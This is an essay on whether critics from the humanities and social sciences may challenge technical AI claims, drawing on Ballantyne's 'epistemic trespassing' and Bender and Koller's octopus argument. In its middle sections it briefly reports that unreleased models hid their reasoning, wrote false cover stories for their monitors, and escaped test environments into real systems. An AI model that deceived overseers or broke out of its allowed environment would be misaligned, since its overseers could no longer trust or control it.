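# Whether critics from the humanities and social sciences are entitled to challenge technical claims about AI

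## What the dispute is about and who is in it

AI researchers and forecasters make claims about how intelligent machines are, how much more intelligent they will become, and whether they could endanger human life. These claims reach well beyond computer science, and linguists, historians, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have disputed them for decades. A common reply is that these critics lack the expertise to judge. The argument over who may challenge such claims, and how much weight a challenge deserves, reached an unusually large audience in the autumn of 2026.

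On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.) He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), soon agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

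Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing modern AI, had already left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning, but Coxon's reached a far larger audience. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg explains the difference using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

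Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he left before any of his shares there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

Hubinger's figure was a personal judgment, and other people's estimates differ widely. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, cites a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine expert forecasters who in 2023 estimated a 30.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. It also mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. These estimates cover different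 events and periods, which explains part of the gap. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, concludes that the numbers vary so widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, though it is hard to see how she could know that if we are clueless.

### Philip Ball's reply

The science writer Philip Ball answered in Prospect magazine that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". A frame is a description that makes some comparisons and questions seem more relevant than others. Describing AI as a new species, for example, raises the question of which species will win, while describing it as a product raises the question of who pays when it fails.

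Ball first complains that interviewers assume the people who make a technology know best what it will do, and so ask little about where the claims come from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with a gasp. Ball thinks a long run of stories prepared the audience for this, from *Frankenstein* in 1818 to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity.

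Ball also attacks the way the industry compares minds with machines. Companies commonly define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to match an average person at any cognitive task. Ball writes that when asked about empathy, they leave it out, so "general" covers whatever they can measure and sell. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this account, broadcasters too readily believe people from the industry, whether they predict paradise or ruin, and either ignore critics or confine them to a small role as sceptics.

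The article is stronger on the interviewers than on the forecast. People told stories about murderous robots long before any robot existed, but that doesn't make extinction less likely. Ball also makes a weak supporting point, that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. By the time he wrote, general-purpose language models were doing much of the work of professional programmers.

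His central point still holds despite this. A probability means little until someone says which event it refers to and how that event would come about, and a frame can settle much of that before anyone writes down a number. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an article on science reporting, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) makes the related argument, without any cultural history, that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack cannot by itself establish the probability of extinction.

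### Futurists, critics and technical claims

"AI futurism" is a convenient name for forecasts and scenarios in which AI matches or exceeds human ability and transforms or endangers society. It covers hopeful forecasts as well as fearful ones like Hubinger's 10%. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, for example. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes hope and fear as two sides of the same coin, because both assume that the arrival of powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

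In this dispute, critics are people who use the methods of the humanities or social sciences to challenge AI futurism, whatever their own degree. Cal Newport is a computer scientist, but he counts as a critic because Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* attributes to him the sociological argument that AI leaders talk about imminent transformation because their social circle has always talked that way. Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google Brain, is a different sort of sceptic. He calls the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*, but he speaks as an engineer and wants the industry to work on better testing and safeguards.

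A technical claim is a claim about what AI systems can do, will do or may cause that the speaker presents as based on AI research. The dispute is often about whether it really is based on that research. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that extinction forecasts look like the work of qualified experts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

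### What the claims are about

Most of the technical claims in dispute concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, which engineers call pretraining and which was Coxon's field, the network processes passages from an enormous quantity of text and gives a probability to every possible next fragment, a word or part of one. The training program compares these probabilities with the fragment that really comes next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that fragment more probable. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Companies then train the model further on dialogues that they hire people to write, a practice Bender mentions in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta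 en IA* (2026), and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

Scaling means doing all this with more parameters, more data and more computing power. Around 2020 researchers found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow, so they could estimate a larger model's error before building it. But the curve doesn't show which abilities will come with lower error, or whether those abilities will add up to something that surpasses human intelligence. Futurists usually expect that they will, based on what has happened so far, and much of the dispute is about whether that expectation is justified.

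By late 2026 language models work as agents that plan, operate a computer and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A large and growing share of programmers, Singal writes, now supervise agents instead of writing code, and agents start other agents to divide up the work. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Agents have also done things nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, for example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and entered real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The same models still make mistakes, and people who use them every day disagree about how much they understand.

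### Three senses of entitlement

If a historian disputes a forecast about AI, saying that she is entitled to do so may mean that her degree should not bar her from objecting. It may mean that the forecasters, or whoever acts on the forecast, should reply to what she said. Or it may mean that people who cannot check the matter themselves should move towards her view because she holds it. These are different demands. A student who finds a gap in a proof deserves a reply from the mathematician, but nobody need take the student's word on the rest of mathematics.

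People in the dispute often argue for one of these and conclude another. Smith's column on the Coxon affair is a clear example. He fears that a malicious person, or a group of AI agents, could use a superintelligent system to design a virus that kills most of humanity. He reports that many biologists doubt this because the task would need far better biological data than anyone has. "I urge you not to listen to these biologists," he writes. He argues that biologists know how hard the problem is for humans, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Computers handled natural language badly until language models came along, and forecasters gave AI only a small chance of solving Navier–Stokes soon.

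These are decent reasons to believe the biologists somewhat less, but their objection still needs an answer. The comparison with language, if anything, supports it. Language models had an internet full of text to learn from, whereas the biologists object that the measurements needed to design a virus do not exist yet, and a more capable model does not supply missing data. Smith, who says he is not an AI researcher, began by asking how far to trust a group of experts and ended by advising the public not to listen to them.

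Insiders can also benefit when people move from listening to a group to accepting its conclusions. Ball (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings. Coxon and Hinton can fairly ask to be listened to, but that alone doesn't justify the bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders was already preparing.

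The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent sceptic about the industry's promises, takes a more careful position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since Coxon spent about three years among them, but sees less reason to credit such people with expertise about how the world works beyond their technical specialities.

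### Who is on which side

The dispute does not have computer scientists on one side and humanities scholars on the other. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could cause human extinction, is a philosopher. Scott Alexander, who helped write the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is a psychiatrist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is self-taught (The Spectator, 2025).

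Several of the best-known opponents of AI futurism are computer scientists. Timnit Gebru wrote a paper with Émile Torres tracing the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects that words such as "thinking" and "understanding" mislead when applied to computer processing. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier ones such as electricity.

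Bender is hard to classify. TIME reports that she is primarily a linguist and doesn't consider herself an AI researcher. But in 2024 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on computers and language, according to slides from one of her talks (Bender 2024).

The usual labels for the two camps fit poorly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the stereotypes, "Ethics" for those who worry about present harms and "Alignment" for those who worry about uncontrollable AI, and disputes them. It calls "Ethics" a misleading name for the first camp because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future and tend to worry about extinction. People also disagree about several questions, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence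 and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction, and an answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

A person's discipline is probably still informative. If the survey that Smith cites is right, concern about extinction is common among AI researchers. But a rule that kept outsiders away from technical claims would exclude Bostrom, Alexander and Yudkowsky along with the historians. Insiders are also accused of ignorance. Marcus complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses his complaint.

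### Four positions

Almost everyone in the dispute grants critics the freedom to object. The disagreement is mostly over who owes them an answer and whether anyone owes them belief, and four positions recur:

- Outsiders should leave technical claims to technical researchers, because they usually lack the evidence and the skills to judge them.
- Intelligence and language are the critics' own subjects, so on some of the central questions the linguists, psychologists and philosophers are the experts and the AI researchers are the outsiders.
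- A forecast about AI and society mixes several kinds of expertise, from computer science to economics, biology and politics, and no single group can vouch for all of it.
- Only the argument counts, and the credentials of the person who makes it are beside the point.

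## The case for leaving technical claims to technical researchers

A serious argument supports leaving technical claims to technical researchers, though telling outsiders to do so can sound like snobbery. People who are very good at one subject are often poor judges of another, and they rarely notice.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne develops this argument in "Epistemic Trespassing" (*Mind*, 2018). His best example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his vitamin C campaign.

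### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. The definition doesn't require a degree or correct views. Newton, for example, was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgment on another field's questions while lacking its evidence, its skills or both.

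Ballantyne thinks a less obvious kind of trespassing than Pauling's is very common, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these "hybridized questions". To explain why the dinosaurs died out, for instance, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could wipe out humanity is surely a hybridized question too, so an expert who answers it alone is working partly outside her field.

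A researcher may believe a claim while knowing that another field has evidence about it that she can't assess. She then has a reason to be less confident, because she reached her view without part of the relevant evidence, though this doesn't show that the claim is false. Someone might object that a mechanic who has run one reliable test on an engine needn't run a second, slower one. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows one test is enough, whereas the researcher has already admitted that her question needs more than her own field supplies. He leaves open how far her confidence should fall.

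A trespasser, someone who judges claims outside her field, can keep her confidence only if she has good reason to think her lack of expertise does no harm. Ballantyne considers three such defences and thinks trespassers can rarely use any of them.

One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is a fair thing to say about astrology. But an outsider is badly placed to tell whether a field is worthless, and Ballantyne has lost count of the philosophers from other specialities who have told him that a famous problem in his own is a waste of time. (Noah Smith has answered that experts also squat on questions they have no special ability to settle.)

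A critic could also argue that evidence from her own field already settles the matter, but then she has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to say most often that their skills transfer, and he responds with experiments on learning. In 1941, boys at a Cincinnati school shot a BB gun at an underwater target. The experimenters had first taught one group how light bends at the surface, which makes the target appear to be where it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit the target than the others did. So skills can transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one, but they transfer less well when the tasks differ more. Brazilian children who calculated correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums on paper at school. Ballantyne concludes that an expert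 needs a track record in the new field before she can trust her skills there. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz without having studied it, it is sensible to ask to hear her play some. And even an expert whose skills transfer lacks the other field's evidence.

Trespassers tend not to notice any of this, and Ballantyne explains why using work by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct judgment in a field as to make one, so people who lack it can't see that they lack it. Some psychologists think that part of the effect Kruger and Dunning measured is a statistical artefact. Ballantyne's argument can still hold if they are right, because it requires only that feeling competent is poor evidence of being competent.

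Ballantyne doesn't want experts to stay within their own fields, though. He thinks investigating another field's question is often fine, but he distinguishes that from holding a confident opinion about it. An expert can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed that free will was an illusion. She can ask a narrower question, or make a conditional claim such as "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". Or she can work with someone from the other field who tests her answer and finds it sound, which Ballantyne compares to an easement, the legal right to cross a neighbour's land.

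The argument leaves critics of AI futurism free to object, but it counts against the idea that anyone is obliged to believe them. Ballantyne doesn't ask whether anyone owes them an answer, though he does count the effort experts spend refuting trespassers among the harms of trespassing.

### What researchers can see and critics can't

Ball complained in Prospect that people assume the makers of a technology know best. By Ballantyne's definition of an expert, the makers of AI might know best, because they have evidence that nobody else has.

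Technical researchers work with systems that the public has never used. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Critics who judge AI by public chatbots are therefore judging earlier and weaker systems.

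Staff also use far more computing power than consumers can. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, estimates that one research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous consumer subscription allows in that time. This is an investor's rough calculation from list prices, but there would still be a gap even if it were off by a good deal.

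Researchers also know how benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, go wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was 14.5 hours. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* quotes METR's warning that the figure was "extremely noisy", with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours. The model could already do nearly all the test tasks, so the test could hardly measure the limit of its ability, and the top of the range was much longer than any task in the test. A newspaper reader who saw only the 14.5-hour figure might think it was as exact as a height or a weight.

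People who train models also learn things they seldom write down, such as which runs failed and which odd behaviour went away with a small change. This knowledge comes with what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work. A critic could read every published paper without learning these things.

### Two accusations from 2026

On 10 April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about a growing gap in how people understand AI. Karpathy thought that many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at videos of the voice mode fumbling simple questions, he wrote, while OpenAI's best paid coding model was doing far more advanced work. Willison confirmed part of this, noting that the voice mode ran on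 a much older model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024.

The journalist Kelsey Piper was harsher the same year, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She criticized Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who had written that language models make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word and do not think. Piper replied that this describes only the first stage of training. Later training teaches a model to respond to a question by answering it. To show the difference, she installed GPT-2, an old model that has had no later training, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued her question with an invented passage about a politician's career.

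One of Piper's readers objected that every language model is still a next-word predictor, and the reader is right about the mechanism. But after the later training, a chatbot's probabilities no longer estimate what would come next in an internet document. They favour whatever earned approval or completed the task. So Harper's description of the mechanism is correct, but it doesn't show what the system can or can't do. In Ballantyne's terms, Harper treated one fact from outside his field as if it settled the question.

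Piper adds that journalists and sociologists mostly scorn AI, while programmers and economists are mostly impressed because they have watched it do things they knew to be hard. Her explanation rests on differences in evidence and skill, as Ballantyne's argument requires, but she offers it from experience and gives no figures.

### Objections from secrecy and disagreement

If only insiders can see the decisive evidence, the public has trouble telling experts from people speaking outside their field. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, points out that laypeople usually identify experts partly by whether they give reasons and respond to criticism, and hidden evidence makes both difficult. He cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with excellent credentials, who put the chance of catastrophe soon after human-level AI at about 50% without showing how he reached the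 number.

Some of the hidden evidence has since become public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This supports insiders' claims about the models' abilities. Their claims about how hard the models are to control still rest more on their word, and Mills's sources are mostly anonymous.

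People with access don't agree either. Some of those sources believe the control problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. AI experts outside the two companies disagree even more widely. Andrew Ng suggested in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk", about as worrying as an alien landing. Yet Kaplan has also argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so researchers can agree on what the machines can do and still disagree about the danger.

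A defender of deference can reply that nobody thinks a historian should choose a treatment because doctors disagree about it. A layperson can still defer to the whole range of expert opinion, which surveys try to measure. This seems right, but expert opinion varies so widely that deferring to it means being very uncertain, and doing so supports Hubinger's 10% no more than Kaplan's aliens.

### Engineers trespass too

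Building a system and forecasting its effects are different skills. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* advises readers not to mistake lab employees' confidence for knowledge, because their percentages are guesses about what might happen after years of further development. Ballantyne's work on the transfer of expertise supports this. Predicting what the next model can do is close to a researcher's daily work, but predicting how governments, armies and hospitals will respond to it is far from that work.

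In *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill accuses the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton of making claims outside his own expertise. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Cantrill thinks Hinton got this wrong because he didn't know what radiologists do all day, which includes much more than reading scans. He argues that catastrophes are even harder for one specialist to judge, because they involve long chains of causes across many fields. When a plane crashes, American investigators send a team of specialists from different fields for this reason.

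Cantrill prefers the method of a RAND report on extinction by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues. They consulted 11 RAND experts, six of them in biotechnology, but deliberately spoke to no AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what abilities an AI would need to cause extinction in each scenario. This is the kind of conditional claim that Ballantyne allows. But Cantrill goes too far when he gives the report considerably more weight than the labs' forecasts. Vermeer's team set aside the question of which abilities AI will acquire, and the labs' staff know more about that than about anything else in the debate.

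The same difficulty arises with jobs. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others, including executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement urging action on AI's effects, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A month earlier The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI and employment. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. The engineers signed the statement alongside economists, but that shows much less than the kind of easement Ballantyne had in mind, in which a colleague tests your answer.

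In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker made the broadest form of the complaint, calling discussions of AI's existential threat "unmoored from" evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and the history of technology (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). If he is right, the forecasters are making claims in at least four fields outside their expertise. But he also included "real AI" in his list, so by his own standard critics need to know something about that too.

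### Asking for evidence instead of a credential

A weaker version of the case avoids most of these objections. It requires anyone who makes or disputes a technical claim to know the evidence on it, wherever they learned it. Defenders of AI futurism can hardly ask for much more, since Piper is a journalist and Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander argues from studies and Pinker's earlier remarks about AI, not from technical credentials.

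Critics can meet this standard. *Against Credulous AI Hype* examines how Anthropic tested one of its models at attacking a web browser, which produced a widely repeated success rate, and finds that the copy of the browser lacked some critical defences. Finding this took careful reading but no experience of training models. METR's warning about its own figure was also public, and Piper had GPT-2 running within five minutes.

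The standard also applies to insiders. An engineer who forecasts unemployment has to know what labour economists have found, and one who forecasts a pandemic has to know what virologists say about making viruses. The standard is hardest to apply to unreleased models, where outsiders have little evidence to study. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who studies AI, told Kokal in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that "it's very hard as an outsider to judge any of this", referring to the September warnings. She then turned to harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers, which outsiders can investigate without a company's permission.

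## The case that intelligence and language are the critics' own subjects

Some critics argue that the AI researchers are the ones trespassing. When an AI researcher says that a model understands English, the claim is about understanding and English as well as the model, and linguists, psychologists and philosophers were studying those subjects long before anyone built a chatbot. On this view, the AI researcher needs the track record that Ballantyne asks of trespassers.

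AI researchers have made claims of this kind since the field got its name. When John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects that calling this a conjecture spared them from defending it or defining its terms.

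### Computing as the general science and everything else as a "domain"

In a February 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist what she called the "logic of domains".

*The logic of domains* (Ribes, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examines how computer scientists often call other people's subjects domains, so that a biologist is a "domain expert" on life and a geologist is one on the earth. The word implies that someone outside the domains has a method that works in all of them. The paper traces this idea to early AI. In 1959 Herbert Simon and two co-authors described the General Problem Solver, a program that had general methods of reasoning and needed only the rules of each new subject.

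The same idea now affects who gets research money. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation invited mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists to set up centres for the theory of data science. It told applicants that domain scientists "should serve as a resource" to keep the work relevant to the real world. It also warned that a proposal focused on one domain might not appeal to the reviewers, who would be mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists.

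Bender replies that knowing how to automate things is one kind of expertise among many and doesn't give anyone an outside view of the others. She also thinks that treating it as an outside view makes AI companies look neutral when they aren't. A company can dismiss a specialist's objection as an attempt to save her job, while its own stake is harder to see because its product is supposed to be for everyone.

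Simon's hope looks better now than it did when his program was limited to puzzles and chess. Much the same training procedure produces models that write poems, legal letters and computer code, without linguists supplying the rules of grammar. But a method that works on every subject doesn't make its user an expert in them all, just as a statistician who can analyse trials of any drug still has to ask a doctor what counts as a cure.

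Ribes and colleagues describe the logic of domains more than they condemn it, and they note that almost nobody has studied its consequences. In a later article, *Computational Universalism, or, Attending to Relationalities at Scale*, Lee and Ribes (2025) warn social scientists against adopting computing's division of the world into domains themselves. A linguist who says that language is her domain has accepted the division she meant to resist. Her case is better if it rests on what linguists have learned about language.

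In the lecture, Bender also criticized the ranking of academic fields, citing a talk by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her. In *The Hierarchy of Knowledge in Machine Learning & Related Fields*, Gebru (2021) argued that machine learning researchers value contributions from physics more than those from race and gender studies, and undervalue some kinds of work, such as collecting and labelling data. If she is right, a physicist who challenges a claim about AI is more likely to get an answer than a sociologist who does the same. Gebru took her examples from her own life, education and work, so the talk illustrates the ranking but doesn't measure it.

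### What humanities scholars say they can contribute

In the lecture, Bender said that AI companies want people to believe that only the text matters. She argued that "the meaning is not in the text" and gave an example. One person, wondering whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining. The other says yes. "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," says the first, and the second replies, "I didn't say that." The first speaker inferred advice that the word "yes" doesn't contain, using knowledge of rain, umbrellas and the other person. Readers do the same with authors they will never meet, which helps explain why a chatbot's fluent answer feels as though somebody meant it.

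Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, applies a similar thought to teaching. A colleague had told her about feeling like a coal miner who knows the mine will close. Herzog answers that a humanities course exists to produce people who understand certain things, and that the essays students write are only a means to that.

The fullest recent statement of this case is *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, by Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025). The first of its eight claims is "Models make words, but people make meaning". The paper draws on literary theory, including Roland Barthes's 1967 argument that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation and not on the author's intention. It also reports that when a group of translators tried a professional AI platform on an interview with the Senegalese filmmaker Ousmane Sembène, the platform suggested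 few terms in Twi and Wolof, and those were often far from the French original. Klein and colleagues want humanities scholars to join AI projects at the start as paid co-authors, instead of giving feedback at the end. They grant that experts in optimisation and computer chips should have influence too.

This demand is modest and reasonable for any project that claims to model culture or translate a language. But Klein and colleagues go further, calling the attempt to build artificial general intelligence "a fool's errand" and saying that more data and computing power increasingly fail to make models more accurate. Their reason is that centuries of scholarship show that nobody reaches complete knowledge. But people are generally intelligent without complete knowledge, so a machine might be too. Whether larger models work better is an engineering question, and models have become much more capable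 since January 2025, while companies have kept adding computing power.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) use a story about an octopus to argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. Their argument is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about language models from linguistics.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as sounds or marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. Meaning is then a set M of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression e with an intent i that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Someone who understands "Open the window!" knows which window the speaker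 wants opened.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

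As long as A chats about her day, she may notice nothing. One day she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so O sends that. A is satisfied, though only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then an angry bear chases her. She has a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first. (Bender and Koller put a version of this plea to GPT-2, which gave a useless answer. Later models do far better.)

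The argument assumes that the octopus, O, learns from form alone, as a language model does, that meaning is a link between words and something else, and that this link can't be worked out from the words. Bender and Koller support the last point with a plainer example. Suppose a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Somebody then asks it to run one. This seems unfair, and they say that is the point, because the training data never included what the programs do. More code wouldn't help the model, just as more listening wouldn't help O.

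They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. In one experiment, infants learning English picked up differences between Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is weak support because sounds are form, and language models learn form without interacting with anyone, so they may not need what infants need.

### Replies to the octopus

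Much of the criticism of Bender and Koller's proof concerns its definition of meaning. According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the proof is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) goes further and treats the conclusion as true by definition. If understanding means recovering the speaker's intent from the words, a system that has only words can't do it. Bender and Koller expected this complaint and wrote that they had made their definition as general as they could.

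The main rival account is in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), which denies that what a word refers to determines what it means. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both phrases without knowing this. Much of that understanding consists in knowing how the words connect with other words and ideas, and text is full of such connections. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference and its sense, the way it presents the thing it refers to. A model's internal representations might carry sense even if they lack reference.

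Another reply is that there is more than one kind of understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that nobody learns to act in the world from text alone, but argues that text is enough to learn how things are related. O couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile, but it could know that coconuts are hard and that people eat them if A and B had mentioned it. Most people know about quarks only in this way.

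Words may also connect to the world in a way the octopus story leaves out. A map can represent a town because the pattern of its lines matches the pattern of the streets, and the words people write about the world might form a pattern that matches it too. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines this as an answer to the story. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) provides some evidence for it, reporting that researchers can map the numbers by which a language model represents words onto the numbers by which a vision model represents images, accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that if researchers have to fit this mapping using labelled pairs of words and pictures, they have provided the link to the world themselves.

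Bender and Koller themselves set the most important limit on their argument. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they say that their argument doesn't apply once the training data include more than form. They concede that a model might learn what Java means from unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input, if its developers equipped it to recognise them. Today's models get more than form from their later training, and many also learn from pictures. The octopus argument therefore doesn't apply to them as it stands, even if it was sound for GPT-2, but that doesn't show that they understand anything.

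In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender still says that language models only manipulate form, and in November she told El Español that readers imagine a mind behind the text where there is none. She may be right, but she now needs an argument that covers the later training.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Claims about AI often rest on test scores, and social scientists have well-developed methods for checking whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A reading comprehension test isn't valid if pupils can answer the questions without reading the passage. Psychologists can check whether the questions cover the whole ability, whether the scores agree with other measures of it, and whether they predict what people do outside the test. They can also change something that shouldn't affect the scores and see whether it does.

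BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao, whom Bender and Koller cite, then added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. BERT's score fell to chance. It had been spotting those words, and people had called this reasoning because of the test's name.

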